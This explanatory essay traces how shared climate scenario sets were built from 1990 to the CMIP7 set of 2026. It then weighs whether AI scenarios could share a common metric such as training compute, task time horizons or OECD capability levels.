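# Climate scenario frameworks as a model and a warning for AI scenarios

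## What climate scenarios are and how successive sets were built

Climate scenarios describe how population, the economy, energy use and greenhouse gas emissions might develop over the coming decades, in enough numerical detail for a climate model to calculate the resulting warming. Researchers have built them in shared sets since 1990. A shared set lets a reader compare a study of floods in one country with a study of harvests in another, because both teams started from the same emissions. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the United Nations body that assesses climate research for governments, has used these sets since its first assessment report, and modellers are now working with the sixth set.

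Writers on advanced AI have no equivalent shared set of scenarios. Governments, laboratories and think tanks each publish their own, and it is often hard to tell whether two scenarios differ about the technology or only about the starting assumptions. Some people have proposed a shared set modeled on the climate ones, so the history of climate scenarios, including the mistakes, is worth knowing.

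### Scenario, pathway, projection and forecast

A scenario is a coherent, plausible description of how the future may develop under stated assumptions. In *The Scenario Model Intercomparison Project for CMIP7 (ScenarioMIP-CMIP7)*, Van Vuuren, O'Neill and colleagues (2026) use nearly this definition and set out the design of the newest set of climate scenarios. One of their scenarios, Medium, assumes that governments keep the climate policies in force in 2025 for the rest of the century and add no new ones. They warn against treating Medium as the most likely future.

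A pathway is one element of a scenario followed over time. In the Medium scenario, for example, world population peaks at 10.1 billion around 2080, according to Hausfather (2026), in *The CMIP7 emissions scenarios*. Many authors use "pathway" and "scenario" interchangeably.

A projection is what a model calculates from a scenario. Hausfather ran the Medium scenario through FaIR, a simple climate model, and projected 2.9°C of warming in 2100 above the 1850–1900 level, with a range of 2.2 to 3.9°C. That range reflects uncertainty about the climate's response. It doesn't account for governments changing their policies, because the scenario fixes those policies.

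A forecast is an estimate of what will actually happen. The glossary to the IPCC's sixth assessment describes a climate forecast as starting from a particular state of the climate system and looking a season, a year or a decade ahead, usually with probabilities. An example is an estimate of next winter's rainfall from today's ocean temperatures. Emissions in 2080 are hard to forecast this way because they depend on decisions that nobody has made yet. In *Scenarios, schmenarios…*, the climate modeller Gavin Schmidt (2026) lists some of what has changed since the first scenarios of the 1980s: the Montreal Protocol on ozone-depleting gases, fracking, the falling price of renewable energy and the Paris Agreement. Schmidt says modellers speak of projections because they could not easily have predicted any of these changes.

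The IPCC (2023) accordingly calls scenarios "neither predictions nor forecasts". *Mitigation scenarios relevant for policymaking*, a poster from its working group on mitigation, adds that they are not projections either. This fits the definitions above, in which a climate model takes a scenario as input and produces a projection.

Scenario builders have also mostly declined to say how likely each scenario is. Some researchers publish probabilistic emissions projections, but Van Vuuren and colleagues left probabilities out of the newest set because they think such estimates rest on subjective judgments that the wider community does not share. They require only that every scenario be plausible, meaning it has a non-negligible chance of occurring, and they concede that judging plausibility is also subjective.

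### From storyline to impact study

The work starts with a storyline, a prose account of politics, technology, trade and demography. In the storyline for High, the top scenario of the newest set, nationalism resurges. Governments raise trade barriers and concentrate on security at home, international cooperation on climate fails, and national climate policies collapse.

Integrated assessment models (IAMs) turn the storylines into numbers. An IAM links the economy, energy, land use and emissions, and many search for the least costly way to meet conditions set by the modeller. The chapter *Scenarios* (2022), a history of the IPCC's use of scenarios, counts about 30 IAMs in the fifth assessment, most of them from Europe, the United States and Japan. IAMs have no common theory. Their builders mix macroeconomics, engineering, systems analysis and environmental science in different proportions,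 so two IAMs that start from the same storyline can produce different emissions.

For this reason several teams work on each scenario, and the organisers then choose one run, the marker scenario, for everyone to use. ScenarioMIP (2026), the project that selects the scenarios climate models run in common, drew on seven IAM teams for the newest set. The marker for the High scenario came from a model called GCAM. In that run, according to Hausfather's figures, the world emits 55 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide a year in 2100.

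Before climate modellers can use such a run, specialists adjust its emissions to match the historical record, so that there is no jump where the scenario begins. They also map emissions of some gases, and changes in land use, onto a grid, because both climate models and impact studies need data by location, as *Gridded emissions and land-use data for 2005–2100* explains. Earth system models then compute the physical response, including temperature, rainfall and humidity. The groups that run these models coordinate through the Coupled Model Intercomparison Project (CMIP), and each round of CMIP feeds into an IPCC assessment.

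Until recently, ScenarioMIP gave all the models the same concentrations of carbon dioxide. In the seventh round, CMIP7, most runs start from emissions instead, and each model calculates how much of the gas the land and oceans absorb. The range of projected warming will probably be wider because it now includes uncertainty about the carbon cycle.

Finally, impact researchers refine the coarse output of the climate models to a local scale, correct its known biases and combine it with figures for population or income. In a typical case, *Projecting long-term excess risks of major infectious diseases*, a study of extreme weather in Thailand, estimated the burden of disease under four scenarios from the sixth round, CMIP6, ranging from low to high emissions.

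ScenarioMIP deliberately leaves a gap in the chain by asking the IAM teams to exclude the damage that climate change does to harvests, economic growth or ecosystems. If the teams included it, impact researchers would count the same damage twice, and present IAMs cover too few kinds of damage to represent it fairly anyway. As a result, the society in a high-emission scenario develops for a century as though the warming it causes did no harm. Van Vuuren and colleagues acknowledge that their plausibility judgments depend on this assumption, especially for the High scenario.

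Computing demands limit how many scenarios go through the whole chain. An Earth system model takes a lot of effort to set up and a lot of computing power to run, and its output needs a lot of storage. For each CMIP7 scenario, ScenarioMIP encourages groups to complete at least five runs with slightly different starting conditions, to separate the effect of emissions from natural variability. It also wants every scenario to continue to 2150 and at least two of them to 2500. The modelling groups can manage about seven scenarios.

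IAM teams produce far more scenarios than the full climate models can run. The IPCC's fifth assessment covered some 900 mitigation scenarios. The sixth classified a large collection by warming, using simple climate models calibrated partly on the few scenarios that the full models had run. Emulators, fast programs that imitate an Earth system model, may ease this constraint, and Schmidt thinks this could happen soon. So far they have trouble with daily data and with scenarios in which temperature rises past a limit and then falls again.

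The chain is also slow. For CMIP6, getting from the first IAM data to the last climate runs took from 2015 to 2020, and impact researchers could begin only after that. By then, several of the years the IAM teams had projected had already passed.

### Six sets, 1990 to 2026

| Set | Makers | Contents | IPCC assessment |
|---|---|---|---|
| SA90 (1990) | IPCC expert group | 4 scenarios, with and without climate policy | First (1990) |
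| IS92 (1992) | IPCC | 6 scenarios without climate policy | Second (1995) |
| SRES (2000) | IPCC writing team with six modelling groups | 40 scenarios in 4 families, without climate policy | Third (2001), fourth (2007) |
| RCPs (2011) | IAM teams outside the IPCC | 4 concentration pathways | Fifth (2013–14) |
| SSPs (2017) | Research community outside the IPCC | 5 storylines; 8 scenarios for climate models | Sixth (2021–23) |
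| CMIP7 set (2026) | ScenarioMIP with seven IAM teams | 7 scenarios | Seventh (in preparation) |

In the 1980s a modelling group could write its own emissions scenarios. James Hansen's team at NASA wrote three for its 1988 study. An assessment meant for governments needed inputs that several groups could share, and in 1989 an IPCC expert group drew up four scenarios, now known as SA90. The group used two models, one from the US Environmental Protection Agency and one from the Netherlands. Some of the four scenarios included climate policy.

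In 1991 the IPCC asked for an update of its scenarios. The resulting six, IS92a to IS92f, were the first global scenarios with estimates for the full range of greenhouse gases. They also dropped climate policy from their assumptions. Pedersen, Gomes and colleagues (2025), in *Science-policy*, attribute this to the American and Russian delegations, which succeeded in having it excluded after the first assessment.

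An evaluation requested by the IPCC found IS92 out of date on the carbon intensity of energy, on sulphur emissions and on the income gap between rich and poor countries. Researchers and delegates from the Global South also objected that the narratives lacked their perspective. In 1996 the IPCC decided to develop a new set with a much broader group of authors. The result was the special report *Emissions Scenarios* (2000), usually called SRES. More than 50 people from 18 countries wrote it, led by Nebojša Nakićenović of the International Institute for Applied Systems Analysis in Austria.

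The SRES team began with four storylines, arranged along two axes, one running from economic to environmental priorities and the other from global to regional development. A1 is a world of very rapid economic growth and converging incomes. A2 is fragmented and self-reliant, with 15 billion people by 2100. B1 has the same population as A1 but moves quickly towards services and clean technology, while B2 is a world of local solutions and moderate growth. Six modelling groups quantified these storylines and produced 40 scenarios, 26 of which shared assumptions about population and economic output. The team chose six as illustrations, with one each for A2, B1 and B2, and three for A1, which it had split by energy technology.

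The fossil-intensive and mostly non-fossil variants of A1 have almost the same population in 2100 (7.1 and 7.0 billion) and similar world output (525 and 550 trillion dollars at 1990 prices), but coal supplies 29% of primary energy in the first and 1% in the second. SRES concluded that technology matters at least as much to emissions as population and economic growth do. Across all 40 SRES scenarios, cumulative carbon emissions to 2100 range from about 770 to 2,540 billion tonnes.

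None of the 40 scenarios includes a policy aimed at climate change, because the IPCC's terms of reference ruled it out. They do include other policies that affect emissions, such as controls on sulphur pollution. The team assigned no probabilities and called all six groups equally sound. It also told users not to mix components from different scenarios, such as population from one and economic growth from another, because each scenario was consistent only as a whole.

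The next designers deliberately dropped that last rule. SRES had no pathway in which governments act on climate, which limited its use for studying policy, and its design made climate modellers wait for the storylines and the IAM runs. When the IPCC handed scenario development to the research community in 2006, the IAM teams judged that they had no time to start from scratch. They split the task so that climate modellers would get emissions and concentrations first, and the social storylines would follow.

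The first product was the representative concentration pathways (RCPs), published in 2011. The teams chose four existing scenarios from the literature, each from a different IAM, and named them after the strength of their warming effect in 2100: 2.6, 4.5, 6.0 and 8.5 watts per square metre. The lowest was compatible with the goal of limiting warming to 2°C, and negotiators soon favoured it. Both the fifth round of climate model runs (CMIP5) and the fifth assessment used the RCPs. Using existing scenarios was quick, but the four models made different assumptions about population and income, and nobody harmonised them. A difference between two RCPs therefore does not show the effect of any particular social change.

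The shared socioeconomic pathways (SSPs) added the socioeconomic assumptions that the RCPs lacked. They are five storylines with matching figures for population, income, education and urbanisation, and they include neither climate policy nor climate damage. *Achievements and needs for the climate change scenario framework* (O'Neill, Carter and colleagues, 2020) describes both the RCPs and the SSPs as "incomplete by design", and researchers complete them by combining an RCP with an SSP. The designers chose the storylines to differ in how hard it would be to cut emissions (challenges to mitigation) and to cope with warming (challenges to adaptation).

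- SSP1, sustainability: societies put well-being ahead of growth, inequality falls and people use less energy and material, so both challenges are low.
- SSP2, middle of the road: past trends continue, with uneven incomes and partial cooperation between states, and both challenges are moderate.
- SSP3, regional rivalry: countries turn inward, technology advances slowly and population grows fast, and both challenges are high.
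- SSP4, inequality: wide gaps between rich and poor leave many people exposed to climate damage, so challenges to adaptation are high while those to mitigation are low.
- SSP5, fossil-fuelled development: rapid growth on fossil energy makes emissions hard to cut but gives societies the means to protect themselves, so challenges to mitigation are high and those to adaptation low.

For CMIP6, ScenarioMIP selected eight combinations of a storyline and a forcing level. Their names are often confusing, because "SSP5" is a storyline about society and "SSP5-8.5" is an emissions scenario that an IAM team built on it. The sixth assessment's volume on physical science mainly used these eight scenarios. Impact research lagged, as usual, and Pedersen and colleagues note that the literature behind the volume on impacts still relied mainly on the older RCPs. By 2020, O'Neill and colleagues had counted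 more than 1,380 analyses that used the SSPs in some form, most of them for the population and income figures.

The CMIP7 scenarios address several criticisms of the CMIP6 set. They take over from the historical data in 2023 instead of 2015, so that data now includes the pandemic and recent shifts in energy use. Scientists had come to doubt both ends of the old range, and the designers dropped the highest level of emissions as implausible. They also dropped scenarios with no climate policy, because governments had by then adopted many such policies. The scenarios still use the SSP storylines, with population and income figures that researchers revised in 2024.

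ScenarioMIP began the design at a meeting in Reading, England, in June 2023, enlarged its steering committee and consulted an advisory group of about 80 people. The seven scenarios take their names from the course of emissions:

- High assumes that governments roll back existing climate policy, and High-to-Low follows much the same course until steep cuts begin in the second half of the century.
- Medium continues the policies of 2025, and Medium-to-Low departs from it after 2040.
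- Low aims to keep warming likely below 2°C. Very Low and Low-to-Negative both aim for 1.5°C at the end of the century, the second after a larger overshoot.

In Hausfather's runs of a simple climate model, the set spans 1.6 to 3.3°C of warming in 2100, compared with 1.5 to 4.7°C for the CMIP6 scenarios. Earth system modellers began their first runs in spring 2026, and ScenarioMIP released the scenarios' emissions data on 1 September. Results from the Earth system models will replace these figures in the seventh assessment, which Schmidt expects in 2028 or 2029.

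## How radiative forcing lets climate researchers share scenarios

The numbers in the names of the RCPs, such as 4.5 and 8.5, are levels of radiative forcing. *The next generation of scenarios for climate change research and assessment* (Moss, Edmonds and colleagues, 2010) defines this as the change in the balance between incoming and outgoing radiation caused by changes in the composition of the atmosphere. Modellers measure it in watts per square metre (W/m²), relative to pre-industrial conditions. Greenhouse gases raise it by trapping outgoing heat, while most aerosols, the fine particles in polluted air, lower it by reflecting sunlight. The Earth absorbs roughly 240 W/m² of sunlight, so a forcing of 8.5 W/m² is about 3.5% of that.

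### From forcing to concentration

A widely used simplified formula gives the forcing from carbon dioxide alone:

forcing = 5.35 × ln(C/C0)

Here C is the carbon dioxide concentration, C0 is the starting concentration, and ln is the natural logarithm. The formula also works backwards, from a forcing to a concentration. For a forcing of 4.5 W/m² and a pre-industrial C0 of 278 parts per million (ppm), dividing 4.5 by 5.35 gives 0.841. Raising e to that power gives 2.32, and 2.32 times 278 is about 645 ppm. For 8.5 W/m², the multiplier is 4.90 and the concentration is about 1,360 ppm.

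These are concentrations of CO2-equivalent, the amount of carbon dioxide that would by itself cause the same forcing as all of a scenario's gases and particles combined. *A new scenario framework for Climate Change Research* (Van Vuuren, Kriegler and colleagues, 2013) lists rounded values for the four RCPs, and the simplified formula comes within 1% of each.

| Pathway | CO2-equivalent from the formula | Value in van Vuuren, Kriegler and colleagues | Forcing in 2100 |
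|---|---|---|---|
| RCP2.6 | 452 ppm | 450 ppm | Declining |
| RCP4.5 | 645 ppm | 650 ppm | Stabilising |
| RCP6.0 | 853 ppm | 850 ppm | Stabilising |
| RCP8.5 | 1,362 ppm | 1,350 ppm | Rising |

Because forcing rises with the logarithm of the concentration, every doubling adds the same forcing, about 3.7 W/m². Each equal step in forcing therefore takes more gas than the last. Going from 4.5 to 6.0 W/m² takes about 210 ppm, and going from 6.0 to 7.5 would take about 275 ppm.

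Climate models that receive the same radiative forcing produce different amounts of warming, and their results differ more for rainfall and wind in particular regions. Van Vuuren, Kriegler and colleagues therefore advise impact researchers to use results from many climate models. Researchers who can't use that many might pick the models with the largest and smallest change in whatever matters most to their work, such as rainfall in a farming region.

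### The parallel process

Starting from storylines had made SRES slow to use. Work on the scenarios began in 1997 and took about three years. The IPCC's 2001 report covered the first climate results, but a fuller set, and the impact studies based on SRES, did not appear until the 2007 report. By then climate modellers had moved on to a new generation of models. Moss and colleagues point out that the 2007 report therefore contained new climate projections alongside impact studies that used older ones.

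Between 2006 and 2010, researchers agreed on a different order, which they called the parallel process. They would start in the middle of the chain by choosing a few levels of forcing. Climate modellers could then begin their runs at once, while the IAM teams worked out what kinds of society might lead to each level. In a final phase, researchers would combine the climate results with the descriptions of society.

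The first step was to find an existing scenario for each level. Of 324 scenarios in the literature, 32 met the selection criteria and came with data in the required format. The organisers wanted the set to span the published range, with pathways far enough apart for climate models to give distinguishable results. They also wanted an even number of pathways, because people who see an odd number tend to take the middle one as the best estimate. The final choice followed an expert meeting in September 2007 and an open review, and a special committee examined the alternatives for the lowest pathway.

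The approach also saved computing time. Forcing in the four RCPs hardly diverges before 2035, so the climate modellers planned to run only RCP4.5 for projections up to that year. They could use the time saved for finer resolution and larger groups of runs, which give a better picture of extreme weather.

The parallel process sped up only half of the work. Climate modellers had their inputs in time for the fifth assessment, but the full SSPs came out in 2017, three years after that assessment was complete, although parts had circulated earlier. For CMIP6, the IAM teams went back to building emissions from storylines before the climate runs began, which is why names such as SSP2-4.5 combine a storyline with a forcing level.

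### The scenario matrix

Van Vuuren, Kriegler and colleagues proposed a grid, the scenario matrix, to combine societies with climates. Each column is an SSP and each row is a level of forcing. A cell contains the scenarios in which that society ends the century at that forcing. For example, the cell for SSP2 and 4.5 W/m² contains accounts of how a middle-of-the-road world limits its emissions enough to hold forcing to 4.5.

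The matrix works only if the same society can end up at different levels of forcing. The designers made this possible by leaving climate policy out of the SSPs. IAM teams first estimate the forcing each society would reach by 2100 without such policy, and their estimates differ. Modellers then add policies to bring the society down to a lower forcing level in the matrix. Larger reductions take more effort.

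Different societies must also be able to reach the same forcing. SRES had already found that they could, and later work on scenarios with climate policy found very little correlation between forcing and individual drivers such as population or economic growth. A large population with low emissions per person can emit as much as a small one with high emissions per person.

While preparing the CMIP7 set, for example, the IAM teams built versions of the High scenario on SSP3, a world of rival regions, and on SSP5, a world of fast growth on fossil fuels. According to Van Vuuren and colleagues, who described the CMIP7 design in 2026, the emissions were reasonably similar, with SSP5 often slightly higher. ScenarioMIP chose SSP3 for High because a society that struggles to adapt is more interesting to impact researchers. It chose SSP5 for High-to-Low because a rich world with strong international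 institutions could more believably cut its emissions late in the century. High and High-to-Low follow about the same emissions until mid-century, though they describe very different societies.

A researcher who moves down a column keeps the society the same and can compare the cost of stricter climate targets with the damage they avoid. Moving along a row keeps the forcing the same and shows how much the results depend on society. For example, going from 1.5 to 2°C of warming roughly doubles the number of people worldwide who face combined risks to water, energy and land. Among people vulnerable to poverty, exposure to these risks is 8 to 32 times as high under SSP3 as under SSP1.

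Few combinations of SSP and forcing level have their own climate runs. *A perspective on the next generation of Earth system model scenarios* (Meinshausen, Schleussner and colleagues, 2024) notes that ScenarioMIP's CMIP6 runs did not include SSP1 or SSP3 at 4.5 W/m². Impact researchers commonly combine the climate from SSP2-4.5 with population and income figures from another SSP. This is sound only if a given forcing would produce much the same climate under every SSP.

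**Shared policy assumptions.** A cell specifies the society and the forcing but not the policies that lead from one to the other. Governments might use a single worldwide carbon tax or a mix of technology standards. They might all start now, or some might join decades later. These choices strongly affect cost, so a cost estimate from a model with one global carbon market is not comparable with one from a model in which each region acts alone.

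The designers therefore added a third dimension, the shared policy assumptions (SPAs). An SPA sets out the goals of climate policy, the instruments governments use and the obstacles they face. It also covers adaptation, such as how much money poor countries receive to prepare for warming. When researchers use SPAs as a separate axis, they leave out the overall emissions goal, because the forcing level already represents it. The axes are still not fully independent. For instance, in a world where countries cooperate on little else, they are unlikely to all join a climate agreement.

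Some combinations of society and forcing level make no sense, so their cells in the matrix stay empty. If a society moves to efficient, low-carbon energy for reasons of its own, its emissions may never be high enough for 8.5 W/m². When the IAM teams filled in the matrix, only SSP5 reached that level. They could not get SSP3 down to 2.6 W/m², because its countries cooperate too little and its technology advances too slowly.

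An empty cell means that modelers could not produce that combination in their models, which doesn't prove that it is impossible in the real world. In some IAMs, "infeasible" means that the program found no solution, while others apply their own tests. Many impact studies have used unlikely combinations anyway. That matters less when a study covers only the next few decades, or takes a single variable, such as population, to test how sensitive its results are to it.

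### Why forcing works as the link

Van Vuuren, Kriegler and colleagues call forcing a "natural choice" for one axis of the matrix because it links the IAMs to the climate models. IAMs calculate forcing from assumptions about society, and climate models use that forcing to calculate changes in climate. This second step doesn't require information about who burned the coal or why. Carbon dioxide also mixes throughout the atmosphere, so a tonne from India has the same effect on the global climate as a tonne from Canada.

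Forcing is a physical quantity with a unit, so two teams that disagree about economics or politics can still agree on whether a scenario reaches 4.5 W/m². Forcing also puts scenarios in order, which makes it easy to add a missing level. In 2015, as policy discussions turned towards limiting warming to 1.5°C, experts at a meeting pushed for a lower scenario, and ScenarioMIP added one at about 1.9 W/m².

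Researchers can't use population and income to share scenarios with climate modelers, because climate models do not take them as inputs. Temperature would be easier for the public to understand, but it is what climate models are supposed to calculate. The IPCC's sixth assessment sorted some results by level of warming, so a reader could look up the effects of 2°C regardless of the scenario. This is useful, but it leaves out timing. Sea level, for example, responds to warming over centuries, so its rise depends on how fast the world reaches 2°C and how long it stays there.

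However, climate models can't run on a forcing level alone. Each RCP came with a full set of data, including emissions on a half-degree latitude-longitude grid and maps of land use. The forcing level summarizes these data, but it leaves out some things that affect the climate.

### What the forcing number hides

The labels refer to a global average. Aerosols stay in the air for days or weeks, so they mostly affect the climate near where people emit them. Clearing a forest also acts mainly on the local climate, by changing how much sunlight the ground reflects and how much water evaporates from it. Two scenarios could share a global forcing of 4.5 W/m² even if only one has smoggy cities and shrinking forests. Their local climates might then differ, which would undermine combining the climate projected for one society with the population of another.

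In 2013, van Vuuren, Kriegler and colleagues called the seriousness of this problem an open research question. The 2026 design paper treats the problem as less pressing. It says that studies with single climate models had found regional effects from aerosols and land use, but the models disagree on them, so for now these effects give no reliable basis for telling societies apart. That is a reasonable argument for continuing to use the matrix, but it doesn't show that the effects are small, and the same paper expects aerosols to be among the main influences on climate change in the coming decades. Meinshausen and colleagues are more cautious, saying that society and climate can't be separated as cleanly for short-lived pollutants as for well-mixed gases, and that this may limit how freely researchers can swap one society for another.

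The RCPs were poorly suited to studying the question in any case, because sulphur emissions were similar across all the pathways. The SSPs vary more, but their sustainable scenarios combine strict climate policy with strict air pollution control, which makes the effects of the two hard to separate.

A label for forcing in 2100 also leaves out how forcing changes before then. In RCP2.6, forcing peaks at about 3 W/m² and then declines, while in RCP8.5 it is still rising at the end of the century. Scenarios with the same number can also have different mixes of gases. RCP8.5 has lower carbon dioxide emissions than SSP5-8.5 but considerably higher methane and nitrous oxide emissions, and it leads to slightly more warming in the simple climate model that Hausfather used.

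Naming scenarios by their forcing level had a further drawback. Nobody had harmonised the population, technology and policy assumptions behind the four RCPs. A name like RCP6.0 doesn't show those assumptions, and the ascending numbers make the set look like a single experiment with one setting changed. Moss and colleagues warned in 2010 that RCP8.5 could not serve as the no-policy reference for the other three, but many users still compared them this way.

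### Why CMIP7 changed the names and the inputs

The forcing labels were never quite accurate either. Meinshausen and colleagues explain that Earth system models given the same input data produced different forcings, although everyone labelled the runs 1.9 or 2.6. The designers of the CMIP6 scenarios had matched them to their labels using a simple climate model calibrated to the science of the IPCC's fifth assessment. Under the updated science of the sixth, SSP1-2.6 does not necessarily produce a forcing of 2.6.

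The switch to emission-driven runs, in which each model calculates its own carbon dioxide concentration, made this problem worse. When concentrations were fixed in advance, the carbon dioxide in a model's air stayed the same even if its soils and oceans absorbed less carbon as they warmed, or a new forest absorbed more. Now the same scenario leads to a different concentration, and therefore a different forcing, in each model, so no single forcing value would be right for all of them.

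Meinshausen and colleagues proposed naming scenarios with words that describe their emissions and leaving temperature out of the names. ScenarioMIP took a similar approach, with names such as High, Medium and Low.

The change to emissions covers only carbon dioxide. Methane, nitrous oxide and the halocarbons, a group of industrial gases, still enter the core runs as fixed concentrations. ScenarioMIP also supplies carbon dioxide concentrations for models without a working carbon cycle. These are median estimates from simple models, so the groups that use them will probably report a narrower range of outcomes than the emission-driven groups, and readers will have to distinguish the two kinds of result. To measure the difference, ScenarioMIP asks the emission-driven groups to run the Medium scenario a second time with fixed concentrations. Fixed-concentration runs of High and Low have lower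 priority.

Emission-driven models have a weakness, which is that a model that starts from historical emissions can reach the present day with too much or too little carbon dioxide in its air. ScenarioMIP asks groups to report this error as a measure of how well the model performs, and not to correct it artificially. But emission-driven models can better represent policies such as planting forests, whose benefit depends on how the trees cope with a warmer climate.

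The new names also have a drawback, which is that they make it harder to compare new scenarios with old ones. "High" means high only relative to the rest of its own set, and the CMIP7 High is well below the top of the CMIP6 range. Forcing labels allowed at least a rough comparison. Meinshausen and colleagues had suggested keeping one older scenario in the new set, partly to show how the climate models had changed. ScenarioMIP decided against designing any scenario to match CMIP6 forcing because it considered CMIP's standard diagnostic experiments a better test of changes in the models.

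The names also no longer include the storyline, so readers have to look up that four of the seven marker scenarios use SSP2 and none uses SSP4. Meinshausen and colleagues would have attached no storylines to the pathways at all. ScenarioMIP kept them but stressed that they are only illustrations and that researchers should combine the climate results with many other possible societies. The idea behind the matrix therefore remains, with emissions replacing forcing on one axis.

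"Medium" may prove the most awkward of the new scenario names. The RCP designers chose an even number of pathways so that there would be no middle one for readers to mistake for a best estimate. The CMIP7 set has seven scenarios, including one called Medium, and its designers have to rely on a written warning that Medium is not the most likely future.

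## Whether AI scenarios can share a common metric

Radiative forcing lets economists and climate modellers share scenarios without running each other's models. To share scenarios in the same way, writers on AI would need a quantity that links the people who study how AI systems improve with the people who study the effects on jobs, security or politics. It should pass five tests:

- It is measurable, so two teams that examine the same AI system get about the same value.
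- It is ordered, so anyone can say which of two scenarios is higher and add a level between them.
- Many routes lead to the same value, which leaves writers free to combine it with different societies.
- It is sufficient, meaning that impact researchers can start from it and its accompanying data without knowing how the world got there.
- It is stable, so a value means the same in 2030 as in 2026.

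Researchers already use at least six candidates, and none passes every test.

| Candidate | Measurable | Ordered | Many routes | Sufficient | Stable |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training compute | If developers disclose it | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Task time horizon | Up to about 16 hours | Yes | Yes | No | Only with a fixed set of tasks |
| Epoch AI's capabilities index | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | Partly |
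| OECD capability indicators | By expert judgment | Partly | Yes | Partly | Up to human level |
| Share of cognitive work done by AI | Roughly | Yes | Yes | Partly, for economics | Mostly |
| Speed-up of AI research | Poorly | Yes | Yes | No | Unclear |

### Six candidates

Training compute, the number of calculations used to train a model, comes closest to a physical quantity. *Exploring possible AI trajectories through 2030*, a paper by Hobbs, Docherty and colleagues (2026) for the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), reports that the compute used to train leading models has more than quadrupled each year since 2010. It cites an estimate that the trend could last until 2030, when a training run might use 10,000 times as much compute as GPT-4's.

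However, developers can get more capability from the same compute every year. Between 2012 and 2023, the compute needed to reach a given accuracy in predicting text halved about every eight months. If that continued, a developer in 2030 would need a sixty-fourth of the compute needed for the same result in 2026. Recent models also use a lot of compute after training, when they reason through a problem before answering. And developers often keep their figures secret, so outsiders don't know how much compute OpenAI used to train GPT-5.

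The time horizon measures an AI system's capability by the length of the tasks it can do. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, by the AI evaluation organisation METR, describes the method. METR pays skilled people to do a set of tasks and records how long they take. It then runs an AI agent on the same tasks and fits a curve that predicts the agent's chance of success from the human time. The 50% horizon is the task length at which that chance is 50%. For GPT-5, in August 2025, it was 2 hours and 17 minutes. This figure reflects the difficulty of the tasks rather than the agent's working time, which is usually several times shorter than a person's.

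The unit is easy to understand, but it is getting harder to measure as models improve. Most of the tasks behind the original estimates took people eight hours or less (METR 2026). In January 2026, METR moved to a new suite with more long tasks, but acknowledged that it still had relatively few that challenged the latest models (METR 2026). The estimate for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, published in February, had a confidence interval from 5 to 66 hours, according to the newsletter Understanding AI, and METR's David Rein called the measurement "extremely noisy". In May, METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview and warned that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable.

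The horizon also depends on the field. Hobbs and colleagues list 741 minutes for PhD-level science questions and 1.8 minutes for operating a computer by sight, a roughly 400-fold difference. METR's own tasks are mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, with clear goals and results that a program can score. Agents do substantially worse when people judge their work as a whole.

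Epoch AI, a research organisation, combines results from many benchmarks (standard tests of AI models) into a single capabilities index. This helps because a new benchmark can replace one that every model passes. But points on the index have no meaning outside it, so nobody can tell from a model's score how many hours of work it would save. The index also shares the faults of its benchmarks. According to Hobbs and colleagues, test questions leak into training data, developers tune their models to score well, and most tests consist of short problems with easily checked answers.

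The OECD's capability indicators, still a trial version, compare AI with people on nine abilities, from language to robotic intelligence. Each ability has five levels, with level 5 roughly matching human ability. The first scores, published in mid-2025, put the systems of late 2024 at level 2 or 3 on every ability. The indicators cover far more than software, which makes them useful for a study of nursing or warehouse work. But they are coarse, since one level may span years of progress, and they depend on expert judgment.

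An economist might prefer to measure what AI does instead of what it can do. *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI* (Korinek, Jones and colleagues, 2026) multiplies the share of the economy's tasks that AI affects by the share of cases in which people actually use it. It estimates these at 14% and 10% for mid-2026, so AI performs 1.4% of all work, or about 2% of cognitive work. Both figures are rough. The 14% comes from data on how people use one assistant, Anthropic's Claude. The 10% is based on surveys in which 18% of US firms reported using AI, lowered because those firms use it for only some of their work. The product also doesn't distinguish weak AI in general use from strong AI that few people use, since either could produce a share of 12%.

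The speed-up of AI research is how much faster developers make progress with AI's help than without it. It matters most in scenarios where AI progress speeds up further AI progress, and it is probably the hardest of the six to measure. People judge their own speed badly. In one randomised trial that Hobbs and colleagues cite, experienced developers worked about 20% more slowly with AI tools but believed they had worked faster. Other trials found gains of 26 to 30%. METR (2026) criticised Anthropic's use of a staff survey in its February 2026 risk report, citing the survey's sample size and the granularity and framing of its questions.

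Code output is not a much better guide. Kwa, a METR researcher, tried to infer the speed-up from Anthropic's code output in the second quarter of 2026, but others at METR disagree with the assumptions. If coding takes half of a researcher's time and nothing can replace the other half, even instant coding only doubles the amount of research. Researchers may also write more code simply because it has become easier.

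### The OECD's four trajectories

Hobbs and colleagues used the capability indicators to define four trajectories to 2030, without assigning probabilities to them. They interviewed nine experts, asked a larger OECD expert group to review the drafts, and relied on information available up to October 2025. The experts' expectations mostly matched the two middle trajectories, but all the experts considered a wide range plausible.

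In Progress Stalls, the systems of 2030 resemble those of 2025 and still need detailed instructions and checking. In Progress Slows, they complete well-defined tasks that would take a person hours or days, and people review the important decisions. In Progress Continues, they carry out month-long professional projects on a computer within limits that people set. In Progress Accelerates, they match or surpass people at most or all cognitive work, but robots still mostly lag behind.

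| | Stalls | Slows | Continues | Accelerates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Language | 3 | 4 | 4 | 5 |
| Social interaction | 2 | 3 | 3 | 5 |
| Problem solving | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
| Creativity | 3 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
| Metacognition and critical thinking | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
| Knowledge, learning and memory | 3 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
| Vision | 3 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
| Physical manipulation | 2 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| Robotic intelligence | 2 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
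| Software task length, 50% success | 4 hours | 2 days | 24 days | Over 1 month |

The indicator scores are illustrative and based on judgment. The task lengths extend METR's trend from GPT-5's 137 minutes. In Progress Stalls, task length doubles once more and then stops growing. In Progress Continues, it keeps doubling every seven months. In Progress Slows, each doubling takes 30% longer than the one before, and in Progress Accelerates, each comes 10% faster. The paper describes the 10% as relatively arbitrary. At 30%, the accelerating scenario would arrive in 2027, and at 3%, in 2034.

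They stop the calculation at one month because they think the measure breaks down for longer tasks. Their month is 43,830 minutes, or about 730 hours, which includes nights and weekends. A person with a 40-hour week works about 170 hours a month, so the 24 days in Progress Continues amount to more than three months of human work. Scenario writers would have to agree on whether a day means 24 hours or a working day before they could share this metric.

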